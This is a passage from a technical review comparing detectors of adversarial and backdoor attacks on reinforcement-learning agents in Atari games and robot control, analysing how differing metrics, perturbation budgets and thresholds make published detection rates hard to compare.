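2. It predicts the last hidden layer, $a_{n-1}$, instead of the output probabilities.
3. It minimises the mean squared error instead of the largest error, because the largest error is hard to train on.
4. Its input $v$ joins pieces of several earlier layers, because predicting the end of a deep network from its first layer alone is too hard.

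Training uses only clean images. The detector score is the mean squared error between $m(v)$ and $a_{n-1}$, so scoring an image takes one pass through a small network.

The choice of layers strongly affects detection. On a transformer classifier under PGD, reading only the first attention layer gave an AUROC of 0.70, reading layers 5 to 7 gave 0.87, and reading a layer close to the target gave 0.57. The target is easier to predict from late layers than from early ones, but the attack has also changed the late layers more.

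Mumcu and Yilmaz kept layers 5 to 7 for that classifier in their main results, which include the same attack. The regression network never trains on attacked images, but results on them influenced its design. On Atari, researchers should choose the layers using one attack and report detection rates on other attacks.

### Results on photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested EPS-AD on 500 clean and 500 attacked images at a time. With an attack budget of 4/255, its AUROC was at least 0.999 for all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and 1.0000 for all twelve on ImageNet. The method adds random noise, but the figures hardly changed across five random seeds.

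The hardest case on ImageNet was an optimisation-based attack at 1/255, where the AUROC fell to 0.955. If clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 53% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The paper's main figures are all AUROCs. With 500 clean images, a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate would depend on five of them.

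Mumcu and Yilmaz trained Layer Regression on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 10,000. They also used CIFAR-100. Across six classifiers, seven attacks and both datasets, the detector's AUROC averaged about 0.98, with a low of 0.85.

These tests counted only attacked images that the classifier got wrong and clean images that it got right. Both choices probably improve the detector's results. A failed attack has usually changed the outputs of the classifier's late layers less, which leaves a smaller error for Layer Regression to detect. Clean images that the classifier gets wrong may also be the most likely to cause false alarms.

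Mumcu and Yilmaz also compared the two detectors on 1,000 ImageNet images, with three classifiers and the same seven attacks. Both detectors averaged 0.99. They then varied PGD's perturbation budget from 4/255 to 128/255 against one transformer. Layer Regression performed the same at every budget, but EPS-AD did worse on weaker attacks and dropped considerably at 4/255.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who report an AUROC of 1.0000 for EPS-AD against PGD at 4/255, including on a transformer. The two papers used different classifiers and attack settings, and either difference might explain the gap. The disagreement matters for Atari because attack budgets there are small. The L2 budget that He and colleagues used, about two grey levels per pixel when spread evenly, is smaller than that of the weakest attack in Mumcu and Yilmaz's test.

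In all of these comparisons, the attacks were detector-blind. An adaptive attack does considerably better against Layer Regression.

The detectors also differ greatly in speed. On the same desktop computer, EPS-AD took 3.0 seconds per ImageNet image and Layer Regression took 0.0004 seconds. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds for EPS-AD on ImageNet with 50 noise levels and 0.043 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 20, so its running time depends heavily on image size and the number of noise levels.

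An Atari agent makes a decision about every 0.067 seconds. Layer Regression could easily score an observation in that time, while EPS-AD might need a small diffusion model and few noise levels to do so. Speed matters less for recorded games, but scoring 20,000 clean observations at 3.0 seconds each would still take about 17 hours.

### What has to change for Atari

The code that Zhang and colleagues released uses one diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on ImageNet. Both are designed for colour photographs, while an Atari observation is a stack of four grey images with flat backgrounds and sharp edges. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) shows that a suitable model is feasible. Its defence trains a diffusion model on clean Atari games played by a trained agent, then uses the model to remove perturbations. The paper also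 warns that sampling from a standard diffusion model is slow for real-time decisions.

EPS-AD still reached an AUROC of 0.97 or more on CIFAR-10 with the diffusion model from ImageNet. Both datasets consist of photographs, so this result is only weak evidence that this step can be skipped for game screens.

The researcher must also decide whether to model the four images separately or as one stack. Separate models are simpler, but they cannot detect inconsistent ball positions across consecutive images.

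The number of noise levels also needs tuning. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, EPS-AD had an AUROC of 0.75 with $T$ = 20 and 1.00 with $T$ = 50, while at the larger size it reached 0.99 with $T$ = 20. The kernel must be trained on attacked game frames. If those frames come from FGSM, a high detection rate for FGSM in the final results is partly due to the training.

In principle, EPS-AD should work well on Atari. Much of the Pong screen never changes, so $\sigma_x$ is zero for those pixels. In the simplified model, a perturbation of $\delta$ then moves the density gradient at each of these pixels by $\delta/\sigma_t$ standard deviations, which becomes very large at low noise levels. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning* similarly calls most noisy game frames "invalid", meaning the game could not have produced them. The detection rates below one half that He and colleagues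 report for some attacks in Pong are therefore surprising enough to justify checking the detector first.

Layer Regression's image tests used deep classifiers, and its standard procedure picks three layers at random from the middle three-fifths of the network as inputs. The small Atari network that He and colleagues attacked has only two possible input layers, the convolutional layers that come before the 256-unit hidden layer to be predicted.

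Neither convolutional layer is an ideal input for the regression network. The hidden layer is a simple function of the second convolutional layer's 2,592 outputs (one set of weights, then zero in place of negative values). A regression network given all of those outputs could learn to copy the function exactly, and its error would be close to zero with or without an attack. The first convolutional layer is a better input, but it is only two steps from the target, so the attack's effect has few layers in which to grow. The 2015 network has one more convolutional layer, so it might be slightly easier to protect.

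Mumcu and Yilmaz also keep only a slice of each layer to save computation. In Pong, a slice that leaves out part of the screen could leave out the ball.

Atari attacks may also need to change the late layers less. In the earlier Pong example, "up" was worth 0.70 and "stay" 0.62, so a small shift in the hidden layer was enough to change the action. When several actions have nearly equal values, an attack can succeed without causing the large change that Layer Regression is meant to detect.

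Each victim policy needs its own regression network because each has its own hidden layer. EPS-AD could use one diffusion model for several policies in the same game if its training data cover the positions each policy reaches.

Neither detector comes with a threshold that would suit Atari. The 2024 version of Layer Regression sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on clean training images. This risks setting it too low and raising more false alarms than intended, because a network usually predicts its own training data better than new data. Using clean games that were left out of training avoids the problem. *MDD* (2025), which describes a detector for attacks on voice recognition, also sets its threshold from clean samples alone, at a chosen false positive rate. On Atari, the researcher has to set the threshold separately for each game, and for Layer Regression also for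 each policy, because the size of the errors depends on the network.

The clean games should form three groups, one for training and reference images, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring the false positive rate. Each game must stay whole within one group, because splitting neighbouring frames across groups would make the groups nearly copies of one another.

### Checks to run first

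**AUROC on an obvious attack.** Before testing a subtle attack, the researcher should try one that the detector ought to catch easily, such as PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If PGD changes every pixel by the full amount, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 5.3, or 3.5 times the budget that He and colleagues used. In the direct comparison, both detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.97 or more on photographs against PGD at this strength. An AUROC of 0.7 on Pong would suggest a fault in the setup, and a low detection rate against any other attack would then not be evidence that the attack is stealthy.

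For Layer Regression, it helps to compute this AUROC twice, once for all attacked observations and once for those that changed the agent's action. Only the second is comparable with the image results.

Random noise of the same size as the attack is a useful control. A detector that flags the noise as often as it flags the attack is probably responding to noise in general.

Another good comparison is a very simple detector that records every grey value each pixel takes in clean play, then scores a new observation by how many pixels have a value not recorded for them. Clean and attacked observations should first be rounded to 8 bits in the same way, or the decimals alone could reveal the attack. In Pong, where most of the background is constant, this detector might catch nearly every attack that changes the whole screen by a grey level or more. An attack that it catches but EPS-AD misses has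 evaded EPS-AD, but is hardly stealthy.

A detector trained on one agent's games learns only from the positions that agent reaches, so the researcher should also measure its false positive rate on clean frames from other trained agents, a half-trained agent and one that acts at random. The threshold should stay fixed at the value that gives a 1% false positive rate on the victim's own clean games. For Layer Regression, the other agents' frames have to pass through the victim's network.

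Clean frames from weak agents are especially informative, because these agents lose points and reach positions much like those of an agent under attack. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 20% on these frames, a detector could flag a fifth of the frames in an attacked game even if it could not detect the perturbations. Adding clean frames from weaker agents to the training data and recalibrating the threshold should reduce the problem.

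Rare screens in clean games can cause false positives. In Seaquest, the submarine explodes or surfaces for air. In Qbert, the colours flash when the player completes a level. The first observation of a game can also look unusual, because many programs fill the stack with blank images or four copies of the same image.

An overall false positive rate can hide these cases. If such screens make up 0.5% of clean play and the detector flags all of them, it can still meet a 1% false positive target. If they make up 2% and score higher than every attacked frame, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is zero, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.95.

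A thousand consecutive observations cover only about 67 seconds of play, which may not include a completed level. The remedy is to collect rare screens on purpose and report the false positive rate on them separately.

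## Detectors built for game-playing agents and the figures they report

EPS-AD and Layer Regression examine each observation on its own. A detector built for an agent can also use earlier frames, the agent's actions and the policy's response. In Pong, the last few frames and actions almost determine the next frame, so a detector can compare the frame the agent receives with the expected one. Researchers have built such detectors since 2017 but have evaluated them in very different ways.

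### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, introduced the method that Tekgul and colleagues later rebuilt. The original works in three steps:

1. A prediction network takes the last few frames and actions and predicts the current frame, $\hat{x}_t$.
2. The victim policy computes its action probabilities twice, once for the received frame $x_t$ and once for the predicted frame.
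3. The detector score is the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities:
$$s_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t)\big|$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.7 and "stay" 0.2 on the predicted frame, but 0.2 and 0.7 on the received one, the score is 1.0. Because the score compares actions instead of pixels, a blurry prediction does no harm as long as the policy would act the same way on it.

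The earlier frames may be under attack too. Lin and colleagues argued that this matters little because a perturbation designed to fool the policy only slightly affects the prediction network. In the three games they plotted, the score remained useful for detection throughout attacks lasting 200 frames.

Each prediction network was trained on a million frames from DQN agents that took a random action 30% of the time. The five games were Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacks were FGSM, a version that repeats FGSM in small steps, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.003 (about three-quarters of a grey level). The attacker perturbed each frame with probability one half and knew the policy but not the detector.

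Lin and colleagues counted perturbed frames as positives only if they changed the agent's action, reasoning that including failed attacks could make performance look unreasonably high. For example, if an attacker perturbs 500 of 1,000 frames and changes the action in 250, a program that flags every frame has a precision of 0.50 when all the perturbed frames count as positives, but 0.25 when the failed attacks count as negatives.

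Leaving out failed attacks can also raise a detector's recall, because failed attacks tend to be harder to detect. This probably happened with Layer Regression.

Lin and colleagues reported precision-recall curves, on which visual foresight compared well with three detectors designed for single images. To convert a point on such a curve into a false positive rate, a reader needs to know what share of the frames were positives, which here depends on how often each attack succeeded.

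Detection also improved when the network predicted frames more accurately. Lin and colleagues found this in Pong by testing versions of the network saved at six points in training. A low detection rate from visual foresight could therefore result from a poorly trained prediction network.

Tekgul and colleagues found a more serious weakness in how visual foresight tries to repair the damage. When it detects an attack, it uses the predicted frame to choose the action. With this defence, their Pong agent kept its perfect return of 21 under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, but its return was between −21 and 1 under four attacks that reuse one perturbation throughout a game. One possible reason is that a perturbation present in every earlier frame carries over into the predicted frame.

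These results are returns, so a low result could mean that the defence missed the attack, or that it detected the attack but chose a bad replacement action. False alarms can also lower the return. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the defence lowered the return from 34 to 32 when there was no attack.

### AD3 and the order of actions

The action distribution divergence detector (AD3), which Tekgul and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't look at the images. It relies on the fact that a trained agent's actions follow one another in regular patterns, which an attack disrupts. It works as follows:

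1. The agent plays 12 clean games, and AD3 records how often each action follows each other action.
2. The agent plays another 24 clean games. AD3 measures how far the action pattern in each game departs from the recorded one, and sets a threshold at a high percentile of these distances.
3. In use, AD3 updates the current game's pattern after every action. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a window of time.

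The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single preceding action $a$, it can be written as

$$D_a = \sum_{a'} P_{\text{now}}(a' \mid a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{now}}(a' \mid a)}{P_{\text{clean}}(a' \mid a)}$$

Suppose that in clean Pong games "up" is followed by "up" 80% of the time, "stay" 15% and "down" 5%. If the shares in the current game are 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.47. It would be zero if the shares were the same. (These numbers are invented.)

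An alarm applies to the whole game, so precision and recall here count games instead of frames. Tekgul and colleagues tested three agents (DQN, A2C and PPO) against five attacks at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, which gives 15 combinations per game:

- In Pong, precision and recall were 1.0 in all 15.
- In Freeway, they were 1.0 in 12. In the other three, AD3 raised no false alarms but had a recall of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.
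- In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, precision for the DQN agent was 0.7 against four attacks and 0.2 against the fifth. For the PPO agent it was mostly 0.8. AD3 raised no false alarms for the A2C agent.

If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked games, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall would mean false alarms in about 43% of clean games. In slides on the work, Tekgul and colleagues call AD3 "not effective" in Breakout for this reason.

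How well AD3 works depends on the game, because it needs many actions and the attack has to change enough of them. Early in any game the action counts are small, so the divergence is high even without an attack. In Pong, AD3 could skip the first 400 steps, or about 27 seconds. In Breakout, an agent under attack could lose within 112 steps, so AD3 had to start measuring after only 60, before the counts had settled.

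In Freeway, some attacks changed only 20–30% of the actions in a game, which left the overall pattern close to normal and made the attacks harder for AD3 to detect. Some of the attacks it missed did little harm. The PPO agent's return, for example, stayed high under one of them. But FGSM cut the DQN agent's return from 34 to 0 by changing a small share of its actions, and AD3's recall was still only 0.8.

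The perfect scores in Pong are also uncertain because Tekgul and colleagues tested only ten games, and catching all ten attacked games is compatible with a true recall as low as 0.69. They also chose the settings that gave the best F1 score for each game and agent, which makes the results better than they would be on new games.

### Measuring the curvature of the loss

The detector that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proposed in 2023 examines the policy's response to small changes in the observation. Let $J_a(o) = -\log \pi(a \mid o)$, which is low when the policy is confident in action $a$. The detector takes the action the policy prefers at $o$, moves a small step $\eta$ away from $o$, and compares the actual loss there with a straight-line prediction:

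$$L(o) = J_a(o+\eta) - \big[J_a(o) + \nabla J_a(o)\cdot\eta\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top \nabla^2 J_a(o)\,\eta$$

The right-hand side is the curvature of the loss along $\eta$. If the loss curves downwards, $L$ is negative. The step follows the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, so the detector needs only one gradient and two passes through the policy network for each observation.

The reason to expect a difference between clean and attacked observations comes from how attacks work. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to take action $b$ and looks for an observation that minimises

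$$f(o) = J_b(o) + D(o),$$

where $D$ penalises distance from the clean observation. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot curve downwards in any direction. Let $v$ be the unit vector along which $J_b$ curves downwards most, let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the curvature of $J_b$ in that direction, and let $c$ be the largest curvature of $D$. Then

$$0 \le v^\top \nabla^2 f\, v = \lambda_{\min} + v^\top \nabla^2 D\, v \le \lambda_{\min} + c,$$

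so $\lambda_{\min} \ge -c$. The loss at an attacked observation can curve downwards only so much. Clean observations have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the pixels. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that $L$ was generally negative on clean observations and clearly higher on attacked ones.

This argument applies to the loss for the attacker's chosen action $b$, but the detector measures the loss for the action the policy prefers, which is $b$ only if the attack succeeded. The argument also doesn't show that clean observations curve downwards by more than $c$, which has to be tested by experiment.

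The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for agents trained with a variant of DQN. The momentum and Nesterov attacks are iterative versions of FGSM, and DeepFool moves the observation towards the nearest point where the agent's action changes. The elastic-net attack adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's attack so it changes fewer pixels.

| Game | FGSM | Momentum | Nesterov | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic net |
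|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.736 |
| Seaquest | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.952 | 0.860 | 0.723 | 0.687 |
| River Raid | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.777 |
| Road Runner | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| Alien | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.945 | 0.875 |
| Boxing | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.770 |
| Robotank | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.954 | 0.900 | 0.713 | 0.815 |

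The theory doesn't predict this pattern. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the elastic-net attack explicitly minimise a loss plus a distance penalty, as the theory assumes, but they are the hardest to detect in every game. FGSM, which takes a single step without searching for a minimum, is the easiest.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also ran an image detector from 2019, which measures how random noise changes the relative odds of the possible outputs. At the same false positive rate, it caught only 2.8% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations in Pong, while the curvature detector caught 85%. A researcher who had run only the older detector could have concluded that the attack was almost undetectable.

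An attacker who knows about the curvature detector can add $L$ to the quantity the attack minimises. This reduced the detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.85 to 0.71 in Pong and from 0.72 to 0.38 in Seaquest, while the attack lost at most 10% of its impact.

### Detecting and denoising in robot control

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested their detector on five simulated robots. The agents controlling these robots receive 11 to 376 numbers about the robot's state instead of images. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a network with a memory that compresses each observation and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on clean observations, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones less accurately. The detector score is the largest error among the rebuilt numbers.

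When the score exceeds the threshold, a second network tries to restore the clean observation and passes the result to the policy. A false alarm therefore does less harm than in AD3, where Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game after an alarm. With the defence on and no attack, the robots kept at least 91% of their usual reward.

Xiong and colleagues tested two policies for each robot against four attacks, which perturbed observations only when the agent's estimate of future reward was low. On clean runs, the detector's accuracy was at least 0.95, so its false positive rate was at most 5%. Under attack, nearly all the combinations had an F1 score above 0.94 and a false negative rate below 0.04, so in those cases the detector caught more than 96% of the perturbed observations.

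The two exceptions were attacks on the PPO policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Their F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.88, with false negative rates of 0.00 and 0.01, so the low scores came from false alarms. An F1 of 0.82 with perfect recall implies a precision of 0.69, which means about three alarms in ten were false.

The false positive rate implied by a precision of 0.69 depends on how often the attacker acted. It would be about 5% if 10% of the observations were under attack, and about 44% if half were.

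### Detectors from 2026

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a detector for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the agent before deployment so that it plays normally until a particular trigger appears. In the Atari tests, the trigger was a 3-by-3 patch of random pixels in a corner of the image.

PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction. The variance grows when the input is unlike the training data, so it can serve as a detector score. Guo and Huang fitted the model to 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps, using the observations and the agent's actions. The model requires a complete episode, but a detector has to flag attacks during the game. PolicyGuard therefore joins the game so far to the endings of many recorded games, computes the current step's variance for each combination, and averages the middle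 half of the results.

PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.857 in Pong, 0.869 in Breakout and 0.842 in Space Invaders, on test sets with equal numbers of steps from clean and backdoored agents. STRIP, a detector adapted from image classification, scored higher in all three games, from 0.88 to 0.92. But when Guo and Huang put the bad behaviour in a separate policy that took over whenever the trigger appeared, STRIP's AUROC fell to chance level, while PolicyGuard's results hardly changed.

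PolicyGuard caught 75% of the steps attacked by a newer backdoor attack in Pong, at a false positive rate of 10%, or about 90 false alarms a minute. We can't infer from these figures how well it would detect FGSM, which spreads a faint change over the whole image and doesn't require tampering with the agent.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) proposes the most recent detector, ACTI, which uses two prediction networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. ACTI compares how well the observed step fits each network, measures how far this comparison is from its clean average at the same point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Like visual foresight, it relies on predicting what comes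 next, but it does not use the policy.

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors in six environments, including a miniature Breakout on a 10 by 10 grid. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. In Breakout it reached 0.909, versus 0.805 for PEDM, an older detector that uses a group of prediction networks. ACTI's average false positive rate was still 12.8% at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps.

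The detector did about as well without the backward network, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward one. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC by 0.040 in tests at a middle level of severity, while giving the networks the agent's actions raised it by only 0.010 overall.

All the anomalies were faults, such as sensor noise, missing values and a stuck control, rather than attacks designed to fool the policy. ACTI's results may not apply to gradient-based attacks, which can ruin an agent's play with perturbations so small that random noise of the same size would be harmless.

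The study also gives a reason to distrust some older results. Eight of the 15 detectors showed the same kind of score drift seen in LunarLander, and appeared to detect a fault in the later steps of fault-free episodes.

### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

The table sets these detectors beside the two that He and colleagues used.

| Study and detector | What counts as a positive | Unit | Operating point | Example result |
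|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: visual foresight | Perturbed frame that changed the action | Frame | None fixed; half the frames perturbed | Precision-recall curves |
| Tekgul and colleagues: AD3 | Game under attack | Game | Settings with the best F1 for each game and agent | Precision and recall of 1.0 in Pong |
| Xiong and colleagues: detect-and-denoise | Perturbed robot observation | Time step | One threshold, flagging at most 5% of clean observations | F1 above 0.94 in most tests |
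| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen: curvature | Perturbed observation | Observation | 1% false positive rate | Detection rate of 0.74 to 1.00 in Pong |
| Guo and Huang: PolicyGuard | Step with a backdoor trigger | Time step | All thresholds (AUROC), and one near a 10% false positive rate | AUROC of 0.86 in Pong |
| Mittag and colleagues: ACTI | Step after a fault begins | Time step | All thresholds (AUROC) | AUROC of 0.91 in miniature Breakout |
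| He and colleagues: EPS-AD and Layer Regression | Perturbed observation | Observation | One threshold for each rate | Detection rates of 0.43 and 0.45 for two attacks in Pong |

The last column doesn't show that AD3 is better than PolicyGuard or that the curvature detector is better than EPS-AD, even though their figures look better. The choice of metric alone can produce gaps of this size. The detector in the earlier example with normally distributed scores has an AUROC of 0.92, but its detection rate is 0.37 at a 1% false positive rate, and its best F1 is 0.84 on a test set where half the samples are attacked.

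A detection rate also depends on whether it is counted per game or per frame. AD3's recall of 1.0 in Pong means that it raised an alarm at some point in every attacked game, after at least 400 steps of play. A detector that flags 5% of attacked frames would also raise at least one alarm in almost every attacked game of 1,000 frames, if its errors were independent. But with a false positive rate of 1% per frame, it would raise at least one in almost every clean game of that length.

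The attacks differ too. Lin and colleagues used perturbations smaller than one grey level, Guo and Huang used a patch of random pixels, and Mittag and colleagues used faults not caused by an attacker. The curvature detector's results in Pong range from 0.74 to 1.00 depending on the attack, with everything else held fixed.

Only Tekgul and colleagues tested two of these detectors against the same attacks. At a budget of 0.01 in Pong, the agent with visual foresight lost every game under two of the five attacks, while the agent with AD3 lost none under any. However, a game with AD3 counted as not lost as soon as the alarm went off, whereas the agent with visual foresight had to keep playing and win.

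## Matching attacks before comparing their detection rates

Attacks are as hard to compare as detectors. He et al. tested nine attacks against two detectors, EPS-AD and Layer Regression. One of these attacks could have a lower detection rate than another because it is stealthier, but also because its perturbations are smaller, most of them fail to change the agent's actions, or the detector was trained on examples of the other attack.

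### How the nine attacks differ

Three properties matter most for detection: what guides the perturbation, which frames the attacker alters and what limits the size of the change.

FGSM alters every frame. He et al. attribute FGSM's running time to multiple gradient steps, so they may have used an iterative version instead of the one-step original.

Three of the attacks alter only selected frames:

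- Skip is the value-guided attack from Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. It applies FGSM only when the victim's value estimate is above a threshold (1.4 in their Pong test).
- S-T, short for "strategically timed", waits until the victim strongly prefers one action. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its rule as a threshold on the gap $c(o) = \max_a \pi(a \mid o) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o)$. A policy that gives "up" a probability of 0.80, "stay" 0.15 and "down" 0.05 has a gap of 0.75. S-T then finds the perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation.
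- EDGE picks key frames with a method from research on explaining agents' decisions. It also uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation.

The learned attackers PA-AD, TSGE and PIA use reinforcement learning to find perturbations that lower the victim's total reward over a game, instead of attacking each decision separately. PA-AD splits the search between a "director" and an "actor". TSGE uses a separate "deception policy" to steer the victim towards bad actions. PIA treats the attack as a zero-sum game and is also designed to keep attacked observations statistically close to normal play. He and colleagues attribute PIA's weaker results in robot control to this added goal.

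AdvRL-GAN produces perturbations with a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate real images. He et al. found that the perturbed frames kept much of the structure of the originals even when the pixel differences were large.

He and colleagues' attack, AAT, uses a transformer to choose each perturbation based on the observations, actions and perturbations in windows of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. It is trained on 40,000 recorded games, split equally among FGSM, Skip, S-T, EDGE and random noise. The training rewards perturbations that produce the attacker's chosen action and have a small L2 norm. It involves no detector, so AAT is detector-blind.

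| Attack | What guides the perturbation | Frames altered | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient at the current frame | All | L-infinity budget |
| Skip | Gradient at the current frame | Those with a high estimated reward | L-infinity budget |
| S-T, EDGE | Optimisation at the current frame | Those that seem critical | Distance penalty |
| PA-AD, TSGE | Learning from total reward | No selection mentioned | No figure given |
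| PIA | Learning from total reward | No selection mentioned | Closeness to normal play |
| AdvRL-GAN | Generative network | No selection mentioned | No figure given |
| AAT | Transformer using recent history | All | L2 budget and penalty |

Skip and one-step FGSM compute the same perturbation for the same frame if they have the same budget, so any difference between their detection rates must come from the frames that Skip selects.

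AAT's main novelty is that its perturbations are related over time. EPS-AD and Layer Regression could detect only the part of this relationship within the four stacked images. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether AAT would be easier or harder to detect with a longer memory.

### Converting budgets

Huang and colleagues give a simple way to put different norms on one scale. If an observation has $d$ values and an attacker changes each by $\epsilon$, then

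$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \epsilon, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{d}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \epsilon d.$$

For the usual Atari stack, $\sqrt{d}$ is 168. If pixels run from 0 to 1, AAT's L2 budget of 1.5 corresponds to the earlier figure of about 0.009 per value, and changing every value by 0.003 gives an L2 norm of about 0.5. The 0.003 attacks that Lin and colleagues used to test visual foresight were therefore about a third of the size that He and colleagues allow AAT.

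Rounding to 8-bit images alters these sizes. The last column assumes that the clean pixels are already whole grey levels:

| Change to every value | In grey levels | L2 norm | L2 norm after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.0089 | 2.3 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.68 | 1.98 |

The perturbation in the last row is 12% larger than the one above it before rounding and 50% larger after rounding, because the smaller one rounds down to two grey levels and the larger one rounds up to three.

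The conversion depends on the pixel scale, which papers often leave out. Huang and colleagues specify a scale from 0 to 1. The paper by He and colleagues gives neither the scale nor the budgets of the eight attacks it compares with AAT. If its pixels ran from 0 to 255, an L2 budget of 1.5 spread evenly would change each pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level, so the 0-to-1 scale is much more likely. Writing a budget as a fraction of 255, as Zhang and colleagues do with 4/255, makes the scale clear.

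The relationship between an FGSM budget and an L2 budget also depends on how many values the attacker can change. Kos and Song used a single 42 by 42 image, which has 1,764 values. Their FGSM budget of 0.001 gives an L2 norm of 0.04, a quarter of what the same budget gives on the full stack. An attacker who can alter only the newest image in the stack could use an L2 budget of 1.5 to change each of its pixels by 0.018, twice as much as when the change is spread over all four images.

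Converting budgets between norms doesn't make the attacks equally strong. Every perturbation that meets the L-infinity limit $\epsilon$ also meets the L2 limit $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, and every perturbation that meets that L2 limit also meets the L1 limit $\epsilon d$. The reverse is false, so the L1 attacker has the most options and the L-infinity attacker the fewest. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that, at the same $\epsilon$, L1 attacks lowered the return most, by changing a few pixels a lot.

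One-step FGSM uses its full budget, but AAT may not, because its training penalises perturbation size. A paper should therefore report the average L2 and L-infinity norms of the perturbations it applied. He and colleagues show the mean squared error for some example frames, which is the perturbation's squared L2 norm divided by $d$. They describe AAT's perturbations as minimal and the other attacks' frames as significantly different from the originals. If the detection test used perturbations like these, AAT's low detection rates could be partly due to its smaller perturbations.

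### Equal damage

Matching the size of perturbations is not enough, because one attack may do far more harm than another at the same size. An attacker who wants an agent to play Pong badly would use a smaller perturbation if it still worked. As He and colleagues note, shrinking FGSM's perturbations makes them harder to detect but weakens the attack.

The fairest comparison is therefore between detection rates at the same return. Suppose two attacks on a Pong agent that normally scores 21 give these results (the numbers are invented):

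| L2 budget | Attack A: return | Attack A: detection rate | Attack B: return | Attack B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | −12 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −20 | 0.70 | −5 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | −21 | 0.85 | −12 | 0.60 |

B has the lower detection rate at every budget, but A is stealthier when both attacks bring the return down to −12. At that return, the detector flags 40% of frames under A, which needs a budget of 1.0, and 60% under B, which needs 2.0.

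Pong's minimum score of −21 also makes it hard to match attacks by the damage they do. In the white-box tests on a DQN agent, PA-AD lowered the return to −21.00 and AAT lowered it to −20.96, but either attack might have reached the same return with a smaller perturbation. It would be better to match attacks at a return well above the minimum, such as 0, where a slightly stronger or weaker attack would still change the score. In the same tests, AdvRL-GAN lowered the return only to −12.44, so its detection rate is for an attack that did noticeably less harm.

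### The victim and the attacker's access

The ranking of attacks can change with the victim. In the white-box Breakout results of He and colleagues, TSGE cut a DQN agent's return from 356 to 6, while AdvRL-GAN cut it only to 32. Against an A3C agent, AdvRL-GAN was more effective, with a return of 9 compared with 15 under TSGE. Averaging a detection rate over several victims, or comparing a detection rate from one victim with a return from another, would hide such differences.

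The attacker's access makes an even larger difference. Black-box FGSM barely lowered the DQN agent's score in Pong, though its perturbations can look just as suspicious as white-box ones. Other attacks kept more of their effect. Moving from white-box to black-box access raised the agent's return from −19.36 to −9.22 under EDGE, but only from −20.96 to −18.34 under AAT.

Access can also affect the detector directly. Zhang and colleagues tested older detectors that use a classifier's inner layers. When PGD attacks were computed on a different classifier, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.60 and another's from 0.98 to 0.77. EPS-AD, which uses only the image, stayed at 1.00. Part of the fall may have come from attacks that no longer fooled the protected classifier.

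Layer Regression also reads the victim's layers, so it may miss many black-box perturbations because they have little effect on the victim. He et al. do not state which victim policy or kind of access they used in their detection test.

### Which frames the attacker alters

Attacks on selected frames raise two separate questions: how many frames the attacker alters and which moments they come from.

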